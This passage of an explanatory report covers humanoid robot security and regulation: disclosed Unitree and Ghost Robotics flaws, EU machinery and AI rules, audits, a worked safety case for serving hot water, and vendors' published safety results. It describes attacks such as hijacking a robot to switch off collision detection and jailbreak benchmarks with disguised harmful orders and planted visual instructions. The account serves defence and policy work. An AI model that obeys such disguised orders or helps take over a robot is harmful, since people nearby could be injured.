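It is less clear which robots are safe today. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any software version fixed the flaws in the robot itself. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (4 December 2026). INCIBE's February record of the update flaw names no corrected version.

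NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a further flaw in the Go2, whose control channel did not check who was sending commands. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another Go2 flaw with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. It was not known to have been exploited at the time.

### What security requirements ask for

Robot makers can prevent or limit much of this with a few measures that security standards have long required.

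*Unique credentials* give each robot its own secret keys, so that someone who takes one robot apart doesn't gain access to all the others. Each key must also give access only to what that robot needs. Every Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, but a researcher who extracted one could use it to control a second vacuum through the cloud. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the maker fixed this in July 2026.

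*Signed updates* carry a signature that only the maker can produce. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who reads everything stored in the robot finds only the public key, which cannot sign anything. Encrypting updates with a secret stored in the robot does not prevent forgery once someone extracts the secret.

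*Separation* means that someone who controls the AI software can't change the safety functions. If the speed limiter runs on its own computer and accepts no commands from the main one, a hijacked robot still moves slowly near people. Performance levels don't cover such attacks because they are based on accidental failures. An attacker may be able to switch off two channels at once, even if they rarely fail together by chance.

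Stop commands need protection too. Three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, had no reported fix in early December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that one of them lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and trigger its emergency stop. If an emergency stop cuts a humanoid's power, an outsider who triggers it can make the robot fall on someone. Anyone should be able to use the stop button on the robot itself, but the robot should accept radio stop commands only from authorised devices. A radio stop should also make a walking robot lower itself to the ground in a controlled way.

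*Logs* record who connected to the robot, what they commanded and which software was running. If a robot spills hot water on someone, investigators need these records to tell whether the cause was a hallucination, a harmful order or a takeover. An intruder with full control can delete a log stored on the robot, so a copy should be kept elsewhere.

*Vulnerability handling* means the maker accepts reports from researchers, fixes the flaws and tells owners which version is safe. When the Danish company Universal Robots patched a critical flaw in the software for its industrial arms, the company and CISA published advisories, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*.

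### IEC 62443, ISO 10218 and the Cyber Resilience Act

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for the companies that make components, build them into systems and operate those systems. Operators divide their equipment into *zones* with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, called *conduits*. CIIRC recommends giving the G1 its own zone, with no direct internet access. Approved traffic would pass through a monitored gateway, language and vision models would run on a local computer, and a central server would keep the logs.

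This arrangement would probably have blocked the messages to outside servers. By itself it would not have stopped the Bluetooth attacks, because a nearby attacker's Bluetooth connection doesn't pass through the firewall. Operators would have to treat Bluetooth as another conduit and close it, and Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners in 2025 to switch it off. Few households could run such a network. Disconnecting the robot completely protects best against data leaks, but the owner loses remote updates and some functions.

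IEC 62443 also defines four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, and levels 3 and 4 cover sophisticated attacks with increasing resources. An attack can drop to a lower level after somebody publishes it. Laflamme took about three months to develop the attack on the G1, but someone with a finished tool would need far less skill. AI also makes flaws easier to find. In a test on general software, Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

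The security clauses of ISO 10218:2025 are narrower, because they apply only to industrial robots and only where an intrusion could affect safety. An intruder who switched off collision detection would clearly affect safety, but one who sent battery data to an outside server or spied through the camera probably wouldn't.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a law rather than a voluntary standard, and covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, including household robots. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, its provisions take effect in stages:

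| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law entered into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements for products and for handling flaws |

Makers must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A flaw is "actively exploited" only if someone has used it maliciously, so a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. Laflamme's disclosure came two weeks before the reporting duty began, but even after that date it would not have triggered the duty unless someone had also used the flaws in a real attack.

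From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. They must protect it against unauthorised access, limit the data it processes to what it needs, record security-relevant activity and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A robot placed on the EU market before that date is exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies it, but the reporting duty still applies. Someone who buys a humanoid in 2026 may therefore own it for years without most of these protections. The Machinery Regulation, covered in the next section, adds further requirements.

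Checked against the five measures, Unitree's record looks like this:

| Measure | What the disclosures show |
|---|---|
| Unique credentials | In 2025, robots of several models shared a built-in key. By 2026, a G1 EDU had its own key, but until July the cloud service released it to other people's accounts. |
| Signed updates | In February 2026, a robot could still trust an altered update. |
| Separation | According to Laflamme, an attacker who controlled the G1 EDU could switch off collision detection. |
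| Logging | The G1 sent data without notifying its owner. It is unclear whether its logs would reveal an intruder. |
| Vulnerability handling | Unitree stopped replying to researchers in 2025. In 2026 it cooperated, fixed its cloud service and paid a bounty. |

These gaps don't show that Unitree broke the rules. IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, a G1 in a university laboratory may not count as an industrial robot, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements don't apply yet. But after December 2027, a maker could not lawfully put a robot on sale in the EU if it knew the robot had the flaws found in 2025 and 2026.

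The most worrying gap is the lack of separation between collision detection and the robot's other functions, because separating them may require new hardware if they all run on the same computer. A maker can fix a flaw in the cloud in an afternoon and replace a shared key with an update.

### Can security be scored?

Public benchmarks exist for two of the three kinds of malicious use. Google DeepMind's November 2026 benchmark covers harmful orders disguised as routine ones, and LIBERO-VIFO covers planted visual instructions. For takeovers, there seems to be no comparable public test that ranks robots, although there are databases of flaws and some tools.

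The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of security flaws in robots on 2 December 2026, with help from VicOne. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group found in its first analysis that attackers could use 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had proved such attacks.

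Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* presented an earlier database, built from community contributions. Such databases help owners find out whether their robot has a known flaw, but they can't show which robot is safest, because a robot that nobody has examined would have no listed flaws. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain.

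The country where a robot is made is no better as a measure of its security. In July 2026, the US communications regulator (FCC, 2026) added foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots to its list of security risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the restriction applies to new models but not to robots people already own or models the agency had already authorised. It therefore keeps a new foreign model with excellent security off the market while allowing a G1 with an unpatched flaw to stay in use.

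Ordinary severity scores also leave out the physical danger a compromised robot poses to people. The official score of 7.3 for the 2025 Unitree flaw is based on no effect on availability, meaning whether the machine keeps working. The published demonstration restarted the robot, and a humanoid whose computer restarts while it is standing may fall on someone. Rating the effect on availability as high would raise the score only to 8.0, and an office printer with the same ratings would get the same score. Alias Robotics has developed a scoring system that also counts effects on safety.

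A free simulation tool from VicOne (2026) is closer to a repeatable test. Released in August, it lets developers run selected attacks on a model of their own robot and see whether the simulated robot strays from its task or exceeds its operating limits. According to The Robot Report, the tool grew out of a DEF CON exercise in which researchers attacked AI models, cameras, cloud services and other parts of robots under controlled conditions. But simulated attacks can only reveal weaknesses that the developers have modelled.

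A useful security score would have to treat attacks differently from accidents. Testers can estimate an upper limit on a robot's spill rate from deliveries without a spill, but they can't estimate a limit on takeover risk from failed break-ins in the same way, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They search for one that works and then use it on every robot with the same software.

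Testers could start by assuming that an attacker has already broken in. They would take full control of the AI computer, put a dummy in a chair, and try to push the arm past its speed limit, make the robot fall on the dummy, or make it pour water on the dummy. The result would show how much harm the remaining protections allow, whatever flaw the attacker had used. Testers should report separate results for harmful orders and planted instructions, along with how many harmless requests the robot wrongly refuses. They should also state how close an attacker has to be, since a flaw that works from anywhere through the cloud exposes more owners than one that works only from the next room.

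The score should also include the time to a fix, measured until owners have installed it. Suppose 1,000 robots share a flaw that the maker takes 60 days to fix. If the fix is in the cloud, the total exposure is 60,000 robot-days. If it is an update that half the owners install immediately and the rest install 200 days later, the total is 160,000 robot-days.

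## What the law requires before a robot is sold or used

A company that wants to sell a humanoid in the European Union will usually judge for itself whether the robot meets the safety rules. From 20 January 2027, those rules come mainly from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robots only under the general term "machinery", as Mahler explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024).

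*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. For most machines, the maker carries it out alone, signs an *EU declaration of conformity* and puts the CE mark on the product. By signing, the maker takes legal responsibility for the claim that the product complies. Authorities normally examine a machine only after it is on the market.

For a short list of riskier products, the maker may have to involve a *notified body*, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments. The body might examine one specimen of the product and its design documents, or audit the maker's whole quality system.

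A *harmonised standard* is one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. A product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard limited a robot arm's speed near a person's face, a maker that kept to the limit would not have to justify its own figure. If the standard didn't cover scalds, the maker would still have to address that risk separately. Makers may also prove safety in another way instead of following the standard.

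Makers of walking robots have little to rely on here because the ISO standard for balancing robots is still a draft. Even a finished ISO standard can take time to gain legal effect. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a copyright dispute had delayed the official listing of European standards based on ISO texts, which include most general machine safety standards.

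### One humanoid on its way to market

Suppose a company delivers a humanoid to an office in March 2027 to carry hot drinks to seated visitors. The company must first assess the risks. It defines what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. It then reduces the risks in the usual order, starting with design changes and ending with warnings. The assessment must also cover software updates the company already plans.

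Next, the company checks the robot against the *essential health and safety requirements*, which set goals and mostly let the maker choose the technical solution. Several of them are directly relevant to the example of the cup of hot water.

| What the European Union requires | What it means for the robot with the cup |
|---|---|
| The machine must be stable enough not to fall over during any action | It must stay upright with its arm stretched out towards the visitor |
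| Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard | It must not collapse or drop the cup if the battery or Wi-Fi fails |
| An emergency stop must not create additional risks | Cutting the power to the legs is not good enough if the robot then falls on someone |
| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Mistaking a fold in a blanket for a hand must not end in a scald |
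| Objects the machine holds must not fall | It must not let go of the cup too early |
| Makers must prevent injuries from hot parts and materials | The company might choose cooler water or a lid |

No walking robot on the market could meet a strict reading of the first two requirements. But under a general exception, a maker that can't meet a requirement with the current state of the art must come as close to it as possible. This exception makes it possible to sell a humanoid at all, but it leaves the company to argue that its robot comes close enough. A company that chose legs where a wheeled base would do might have trouble making that argument, since wheels are also part of the state of the art.

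The rules on stopping also fit humanoids badly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned, which would make a standing humanoid fall. A separate provision lets the machine stop with the power on if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The company will have to use that provision or make the robot sit down before it cuts the power.

The control system of a robot with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term discussed below, must also keep the robot within its "defined task and movement space". Mahler points out that users often decide a robot's tasks and change them from day to day. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose humanoid, because defining its task as "anything the owner asks" sets no limit, while a narrow definition such as "carrying drinks on one floor" excludes much of what the company wants to sell the robot for.

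The company collects its evidence in a *technical file*, which it must keep for at least ten years. National authorities can demand that the file include source code or programming logic if they need it to check the robot. The company then chooses an assessment route. Humanoids aren't on the list of riskier machines, so the company can do the assessment itself unless one of the robot's safety functions relies on a "self-evolving" system. It then signs the declaration and adds the CE mark.

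If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE mark. The outside assessment for an embedded "self-evolving" system covers only that system, so the number on a humanoid may mean that the body assessed its person detector but not its balance or grip.

A household robot may not fall under these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that fetches drinks, folds laundry and answers the door is one. If it is, the rules on "self-evolving" safety systems don't apply, and the maker must instead meet the more general safety goals of electrical and radio law. Machines specially designed for research and temporarily used in laboratories are also exempt.

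### What counts as "self-evolving"

The clause that matters most for AI requires outside assessment of any system that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The law doesn't define "self-evolving". The requirement covers both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine, and the maker must still get the outside assessment even if it follows a standard.

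On a narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it keeps learning after somebody starts using it. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word. It also explains why the law includes the word, since "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough if every trained model were self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* likewise treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. The European Union also excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving" in the introduction to the law, and a frozen neural network, whose internal values no longer change, can't learn.

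A broad reading covers any model that learned its behaviour from data, even if its developers froze it before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the unpredictability lawmakers worried about comes from training itself, whenever it happens. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* explicitly includes systems trained before use in its working definition. Both organisations sell assessments and would gain customers from a broad reading. However, the institute's certification arm is also a notified body, so its definition matters in practice to makers who use it for certification.

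The law's introduction also supports this reading. It justifies outside assessment by citing the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. The sentence that excludes software incapable of learning also requires the software to be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a neural network that recognises people has not been programmed to do so in that sense.

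I think the best argument for the broad reading comes from another requirement. Makers must prevent a machine from changing its own safety settings or rules, including while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. That rules out most safety functions that would keep learning in use, so a clause covering only those functions would apply to almost nothing.

Official guidance doesn't settle the question yet. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released four chapters of its own guide in autumn 2026, on cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. By October, the group editing the Commission's guide had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. A maker that is unsure would be wise to involve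 a notified body, even at the risk of paying for an unnecessary assessment, because the product is unlawful if a required assessment is missing.

### Four systems on the same robot

The two readings differ on whether the clause requires a notified body for the AI systems a humanoid might contain, as the table shows.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen VLA that performs a safety function | No | Yes |
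| VLA that performs a safety function and gets monthly updates | Probably not, if the robot learns nothing between updates | Yes |
| Frozen person detector that triggers the stop | No | Yes |
| VLA outside every safety function | No | No |

**The person detector** is the case that robot makers will meet most often. Mahler notes that autonomous mobile machines must either stay inside a set zone or detect obstacles, so a robot that walks among office visitors will need to detect them. Stopping for a person is a safety function, and the Danish Technological Institute cites a camera that detects people around robots as an example of what it examines.

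Even on the narrow reading, a detector sold as a separate product may need outside assessment. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their makers can avoid outside assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In reply to a participant's question, the European Commission said makers would not be excused if such standards were late. But a humanoid maker that builds its own frozen detector into the robot isn't selling a separate device. On the narrow reading, it could apparently assess the detector without a notified body, even if the same detector would need one when sold separately.

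**A frozen VLA** can end up with a safety function without the maker intending it. Few engineers would give it one deliberately, because nobody can prove how rarely it fails. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose the maker writes in its risk assessment that toddlers are safe from hot drinks because the VLA has learned to refuse requests to give them one. That refusal is then a protective measure, and the VLA arguably performs a safety function. If the maker instead fits a lid, limits the water to 40°C and does not rely on the VLA for protection, the VLA performs no safety function.

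Whether anyone else examines the model depends partly on the maker's own paperwork. This gives makers a reason to leave the model's judgement out of the paperwork, but also a reason to make the robot safe without relying on that judgement, which an engineer would want anyway.

**Monthly updates** may make a robot behave differently in June from the version its maker assessed in January. Under the law, a change is a *substantial modification* only if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A company that makes such a change becomes the robot's legal manufacturer and has to assess it again, but this rule does not apply to private owners who modify their own robots.

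The maker's planned updates fall outside that definition, even if one of them makes the VLA worse at noticing children. They belong in the original risk assessment, and the maker must keep later robots of the series in conformity. These duties are a weak check on a model whose next version nobody has tested yet. If a notified body has examined a safety system, the maker must also report changes that could affect the result and get them approved. This would be hard to do with monthly updates, so makers have a good reason to keep the person detector separate from the VLA and update it rarely.

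**A VLA outside every safety function** needs no outside assessment on either reading, even though it controls when the fingers open above someone's lap. The maker's own assessment still has to cover it, because the ban on hazardous control errors applies to the whole robot. If the robot spills boiling water on a visitor, authorities can find afterwards that it broke the rules.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

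The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, on *high-risk* systems. These duties were due to apply to AI in machinery on top of the Machinery Regulation. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where almost none of the high-risk rules apply directly.

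The Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead, through *delegated acts*, which let it amend parts of a law unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on the points above and on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reports would be especially useful for humanoids because no reliable accident rate exists for them.

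The new requirements must apply "by" 2 August 2028, so the Commission may introduce them earlier. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, which leaves up to about 18 months without them. During that time, a humanoid's safety AI is not unregulated:

- The clause on outside assessment applies from the first day.
- Makers of robots with self-evolving behaviour must ensure that people can correct the robot at any time. Its software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their decisions, which the maker keeps for a year.
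- Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, makers can follow those written for the AI Act and benefit from the same presumption of conformity.

The last rule may not help much at first. It concerns requirements that the Commission has not yet added, and delays in AI Act standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The amendment also makes the word "self-evolving" more important. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, or itself the machine, and if product law requires an outside assessment. For a frozen person detector built into a humanoid, whether the law requires that assessment depends on the disputed clause. If the narrow reading prevails, the detector may be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

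The VLA probably isn't high-risk under the amended AI Act either. The Act counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people. A VLA that can scald someone seems to fit the second description, but it isn't high-risk on this basis as long as the Machinery Regulation requires no outside assessment of the VLA.

### The dispute about double regulation

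Machinery makers had argued that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act would make them prove much the same thing twice. Mahler compared the two laws in 2024 and found overlapping rules on human oversight and records. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. At the European Commission's expert meeting in April 2025, Ireland asked whether a maker would need two notified bodies, one for the machine and one for its AI, and got no definitive answer. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and many of them would struggle to pay for two sets of experts.

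EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and European trade unions objected to weakening the AI Act in this way. The legal text gives workers in particular reason for concern. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the EU doesn't require the delegated acts to reflect that duty. The duty would also fit awkwardly there, because the Machinery Regulation mostly covers makers and sellers rather than employers. Workers therefore lose a protection written specifically for AI, although older EU law still requires employers to consult them about new technology.

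The AI Act still covers some of a robot's functions, however machinery is regulated. Mahler gives the example of software that recognises emotions in the workplace, which the Act largely bans. The same rule applies whether the software runs on a laptop or in a humanoid robot.

A single set of rules for one robot seems sensible to me, because a robot serving a hot drink can scald someone through an error in the model, the hand or both, and separate assessments could miss the combination. But protection now depends on how much the Commission puts into the delegated acts. A household humanoid could also face stricter AI rules than an industrial one, because the EU's radio equipment law is still in Section A. If the robot counts as a household appliance with Wi-Fi, the AI Act could apply to its safety systems directly.

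### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE procedure for robots. The duties that apply depend largely on who uses the robot.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their employees' workplace free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury. This duty applies to a company that uses a robot, even if another company built it. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no dedicated standard for robots. Industry standards such as R15.06 are voluntary, but OSHA can use them as evidence that a hazard was known and that the employer could have reduced it. An employer that lets a humanoid work beside people against the maker's instructions would therefore take a considerable legal risk.

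OSHA also generally requires electrical equipment at work to be approved by a recognised private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the product against a particular standard, often focusing on fire and electric shock. Its label on a humanoid is evidence that the robot can keep its balance only if the standard tests for that.

If the person is at home, consumer product law applies. The maker needs no general safety approval before it sells the robot. If it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. Neither of the two systems covers an office visitor, who would mostly have to rely on suing for compensation after an injury.

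The main federal action on humanoids in 2026 described so far is the communications regulator's restriction on new foreign-made models. It addresses national security and does nothing to prevent injuries from American-made humanoids, such as when one falls on someone.

In China, national standards marked GB are mandatory and those marked GB/T are voluntary. A GB/T standard can still become binding in practice if a law refers to it, a contract includes it, or a company publicly declares that its product meets it. China normally issues performance standards of the kind it has written for humanoids as GB/T, so a robot that grasps cups less reliably than the standard specifies would not be illegal for that reason alone.

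China has no binding standard for humanoids, but makers there still have legal duties. The Product Quality Law prohibits products that pose an unreasonable danger to people or property, and radio transmitters need state approval. China differs from the EU largely in timing. In China, as in the United States, much of the argument about a humanoid's physical safety may happen only after someone is hurt, while an EU maker has to assemble its safety argument before the sale.

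### What a humanoid's certificates cover

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has advertised its A2 humanoid with four approvals from three markets. Each approval is limited in scope, though together they sound comprehensive.

| Label | What it covers | What it leaves open for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| CE-MD | Conformity with the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive | How the maker dealt with balance and hot liquids, which only the underlying documents can show |
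| CE-RED | Conformity with EU rules for radio equipment, including basic safety and interference | Whether the robot recognises a toddler or a cracked cup |
| FCC | Radio emissions under US rules | Everything about physical safety |
| CR | A voluntary Chinese robot certificate, limited to the standards named on it | Any danger those standards don't test |

The CE-MD label seems the most relevant and is also the easiest to misunderstand. The 2006 directive didn't require outside examination of robots as such, so a maker could declare conformity itself. Any additional laboratory certificate was voluntary, and its value depends on what the laboratory tested. Robots that reach the EU market from 20 January 2027 will need a declaration under the new regulation, regardless of the labels on earlier robots.

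A certificate for a safety function can cover less and still be more useful to a buyer. Agility plans to have an outside body certify Digit 5, including the software that detects people. If the certificate lists the detector, its software version, the performance level and the conditions of use, a factory manager will know what to rely on and when an update has made it out of date.

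## Audits, safety cases and voluntary company reviews

If only one of a robot's safety functions is certified, the factory manager has to take someone's word for everything else, such as how often the robot lets go of a cup too early. An audit can provide evidence on such questions, but how useful that evidence is depends on who chooses the scope, who sees the records, who may publish the findings and who can keep the robot out of use.

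| | Developer's own audit | Customer's audit | Independent body's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | The developer | The customer, within the contract | The law, a certification scheme or, often, the developer that pays |
| Who sees the evidence | The developer's staff, in full | The customer, usually without source code or records from other sites | The auditor, within the limits of the law or contract |
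| Who may publish | The developer | Usually nobody without the developer's consent | Often only the developer, unless the terms say otherwise |
| Who can stop deployment | The developer's management | The customer, at its own sites | Usually nobody, unless the law requires the auditor's approval |

The maker's own engineers know the robot best and can read every log, but they work for the people who want to ship it. An outside laboratory has less reason to favor the maker, but if it is paid to examine only the emergency stop, its report will cover nothing else. A large customer such as a carmaker can refuse delivery until it has seen the results of the tests it asked for, while someone buying one robot for their home has no such leverage.

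Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models researchers have connected to robots, have put some of these terms in writing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access much like employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays. None of these evaluators appears to have published a test of a model controlling a robot. METR's October review of Anthropic concerned catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Even an evaluator with full access to the model would not see the robot maker's balance controller or safety circuits.

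### A safety case for the cup of hot water

A safety case gives auditors a claim to check, the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for each part. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, explains why a model's benchmark results can't replace a safety case. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests how a model behaves, but it does not certify the whole robot or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

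For the cup, the claim might read: "This humanoid, running this software version, seriously injures someone in fewer than one in a million deliveries of hot water." At one in a million, a household served ten drinks a day would have one serious injury in 274 years, and 10,000 such households would have about 36 a year. Engineers can't decide whether that is acceptable, so somebody has to take responsibility for the one-in-a-million limit before anyone collects evidence.

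The claim also needs limits on use. Suppose the robot may serve only an adult who is awake, in a room with a dry, level floor and no children or pets. The kettle stops at 50°C, the cup has a lid, and the robot puts it on a side table instead of handing it over. With these limits, the owner already gets less than they wanted, because 50°C is lukewarm for tea.

| Sub-claim | Main argument | Evidence needed |
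|---|---|---|
| The robot won't fall on the person | It keeps its balance while it reaches for the table | Many reaches beside a chair, on different floors, with pushes and power cuts |
| The water won't cause a serious burn | It isn't hot enough, and the lid keeps it in | Tests of the thermostat, and of the lid after the robot's hand has squeezed the cup |
| False beliefs won't cause an injury | The robot checks the cup, the table and the person before each step | Trials with missing cups, blankets, sleeping people and a child who walks in |
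| An intruder can't use the robot to injure the person | Protective functions work even if someone hijacks the AI computer | Attacks that start with full control of that computer, and records of how fast owners received past fixes |

The burn argument is the strongest. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, water at 60°C can seriously burn an adult in six seconds, while at 49°C it takes about five minutes. Frail skin burns faster and wet clothes hold heat, so the limit doesn't remove the danger entirely. But a thermostat works regardless of the model's output, and a factory can test thousands of them.

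There is much less evidence on false beliefs. Google reports that its planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct one of five stages of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Confusing neighbouring stages may be harmless, so this figure does not measure the rate of false deliveries, but it suggests that nobody should rely on the planner alone to tell whether the cup is fully on the table. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* finds no benchmark that times a safety response from start to finish on a real robot, which is needed to judge whether a robot would react in time when a child runs in.

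*LEASH* (2026) adds a safety layer with three gates to robots run by general-purpose models, and reports that the layer reduced hazards both in simulation (92 tasks) and on physical robots (13 tasks). However, the planner and all three gates use the same safety policy, so a safety case could not count them as independent checks. For example, if the policy's writer forgot about sleeping people, all four may overlook them.

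Falling is the weakest part of the case. The side table has to be within the person's reach, so the robot must come close enough to fall on them. Suppose it spends ten seconds there per delivery, half of all falls go towards the chair, and every such fall causes a serious injury. If falls may use up a quarter of the total risk, the average time T between falls during this part of the task must satisfy

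10 × 0.5 / T ≤ 1 / 4,000,000, so T ≥ 20 million seconds, or about 5,600 hours.

To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers need three times as long without a fall, or about 16,700 hours of reaching beside a chair. Ten robots working around the clock would take about 70 days, which is expensive but possible. Performance level d would require far more testing, three million hours, because the robot is dangerous in this way for only ten seconds per delivery. But there is no accepted test method for balance, and the results might not apply to other floors if all ten robots are tested on one that happens to suit them.

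The need to balance on legs also weakens the other parts. An intruder who controls the legs can topple the robot, and a small safety circuit can't keep it upright. If the robot is wrong about where the chair is, it can lean too far. Putting the same torso on a wide wheeled base would fix most of these problems, leaving errors about its surroundings as the weakest part.

### What a model update does to the argument

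After a model update, the maker can keep the evidence about the thermostat and lid but has to repeat the trials on false beliefs. The fall tests are a harder case. If the update changes the planner but not the balance controller, it is reasonable to keep their results only if the new planner commands the same movements. A planner that has learned to save time by reaching further may put the robot in positions that the old tests never covered.

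With monthly updates and ten test robots, a maker would never complete the 70 days. It could buy more robots, update less often, or set fixed limits, outside the model, on posture and reach so that each new version has to stay inside the range already tested. The last option seems best, provided the maker shows that the limits themselves don't make the robot fall.

### What Google DeepMind has published

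Google DeepMind publishes *model cards*, short documents on what a model is for, its known limits and its safety results. In the card for ER 2, Google DeepMind writes that its earlier risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 "remain[s] relevant", although ER 2 is based on another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A list of hazards can remain useful when the model changes, but failure rates measured on the old model can't be assumed to hold for the new one. The card refers readers to charts in the release post for its results, and to a separate technical report for the newest safety tests.

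Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* is clearer about the division of labour between the model's developer and the robot maker. It lists new kinds of jailbreak among the risks and recommends combining the vision-language-action (VLA) model with a reasoning model and with safety-critical controllers made for the particular robot. A robot maker that follows this advice has to build and test those controllers itself. Google DeepMind also tells prospective testers that it has not tried its models on every make of robot.

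Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, its benchmark of several hundred prompts for testing disguised harmful orders, on the same day as the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks. ER 2, which Google in July had called its safest model for robots, resisted 82%, so nearly one in five got through. As 凤凰网 points out, the 99.5% does not belong to Gemini Robotics 2.5, though a buyer could easily assume it does. For that model, the company reported higher success rates and faster work on more than 200 real tasks, which are measures of capability.

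Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also mentions the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of its approach to safety. Outsiders can't judge the council's work without knowing what it examined, whether anyone disagreed and whether it can delay a release, none of which is disclosed there. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* similarly notes that the July results came from the company itself, without independent tests.

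Even so, a customer can learn more from these documents than from what most humanoid makers publish. The company names its benchmarks, releases some of them and tells users not to rely on its robot models where a malfunction could injure someone.

### What the robot makers have published

The public record of the robot makers consists mostly of product descriptions, performance figures and plans.

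| Company | Published facts or results | Stated intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics | More than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, mostly behind barriers | Outside certification of Digit 5 |
| Figure AI | 237 of 420 household trials completed in 30 unfamiliar homes | Sales to consumers only after proof of safety and reliability |
| 1X | A soft, light household robot, NEO, on sale since October 2025 | At launch, a ban on handling hot, heavy or sharp objects |
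| Boston Dynamics | Safety instructions for its robot dog Spot, including a distance of two metres from people | The 2022 pledge against armed robots, described below |
| Tesla | Demonstrations of its humanoid Optimus | Another demonstration, and production targets |

None of these companies appears to have published a full safety case for a humanoid near people. 1X's restriction is the most useful entry for the hot cup example because it excludes the task. The limit is sensible, but a customer would still want to know how the robot recognises a hot cup and whether a remote operator can override the ban.

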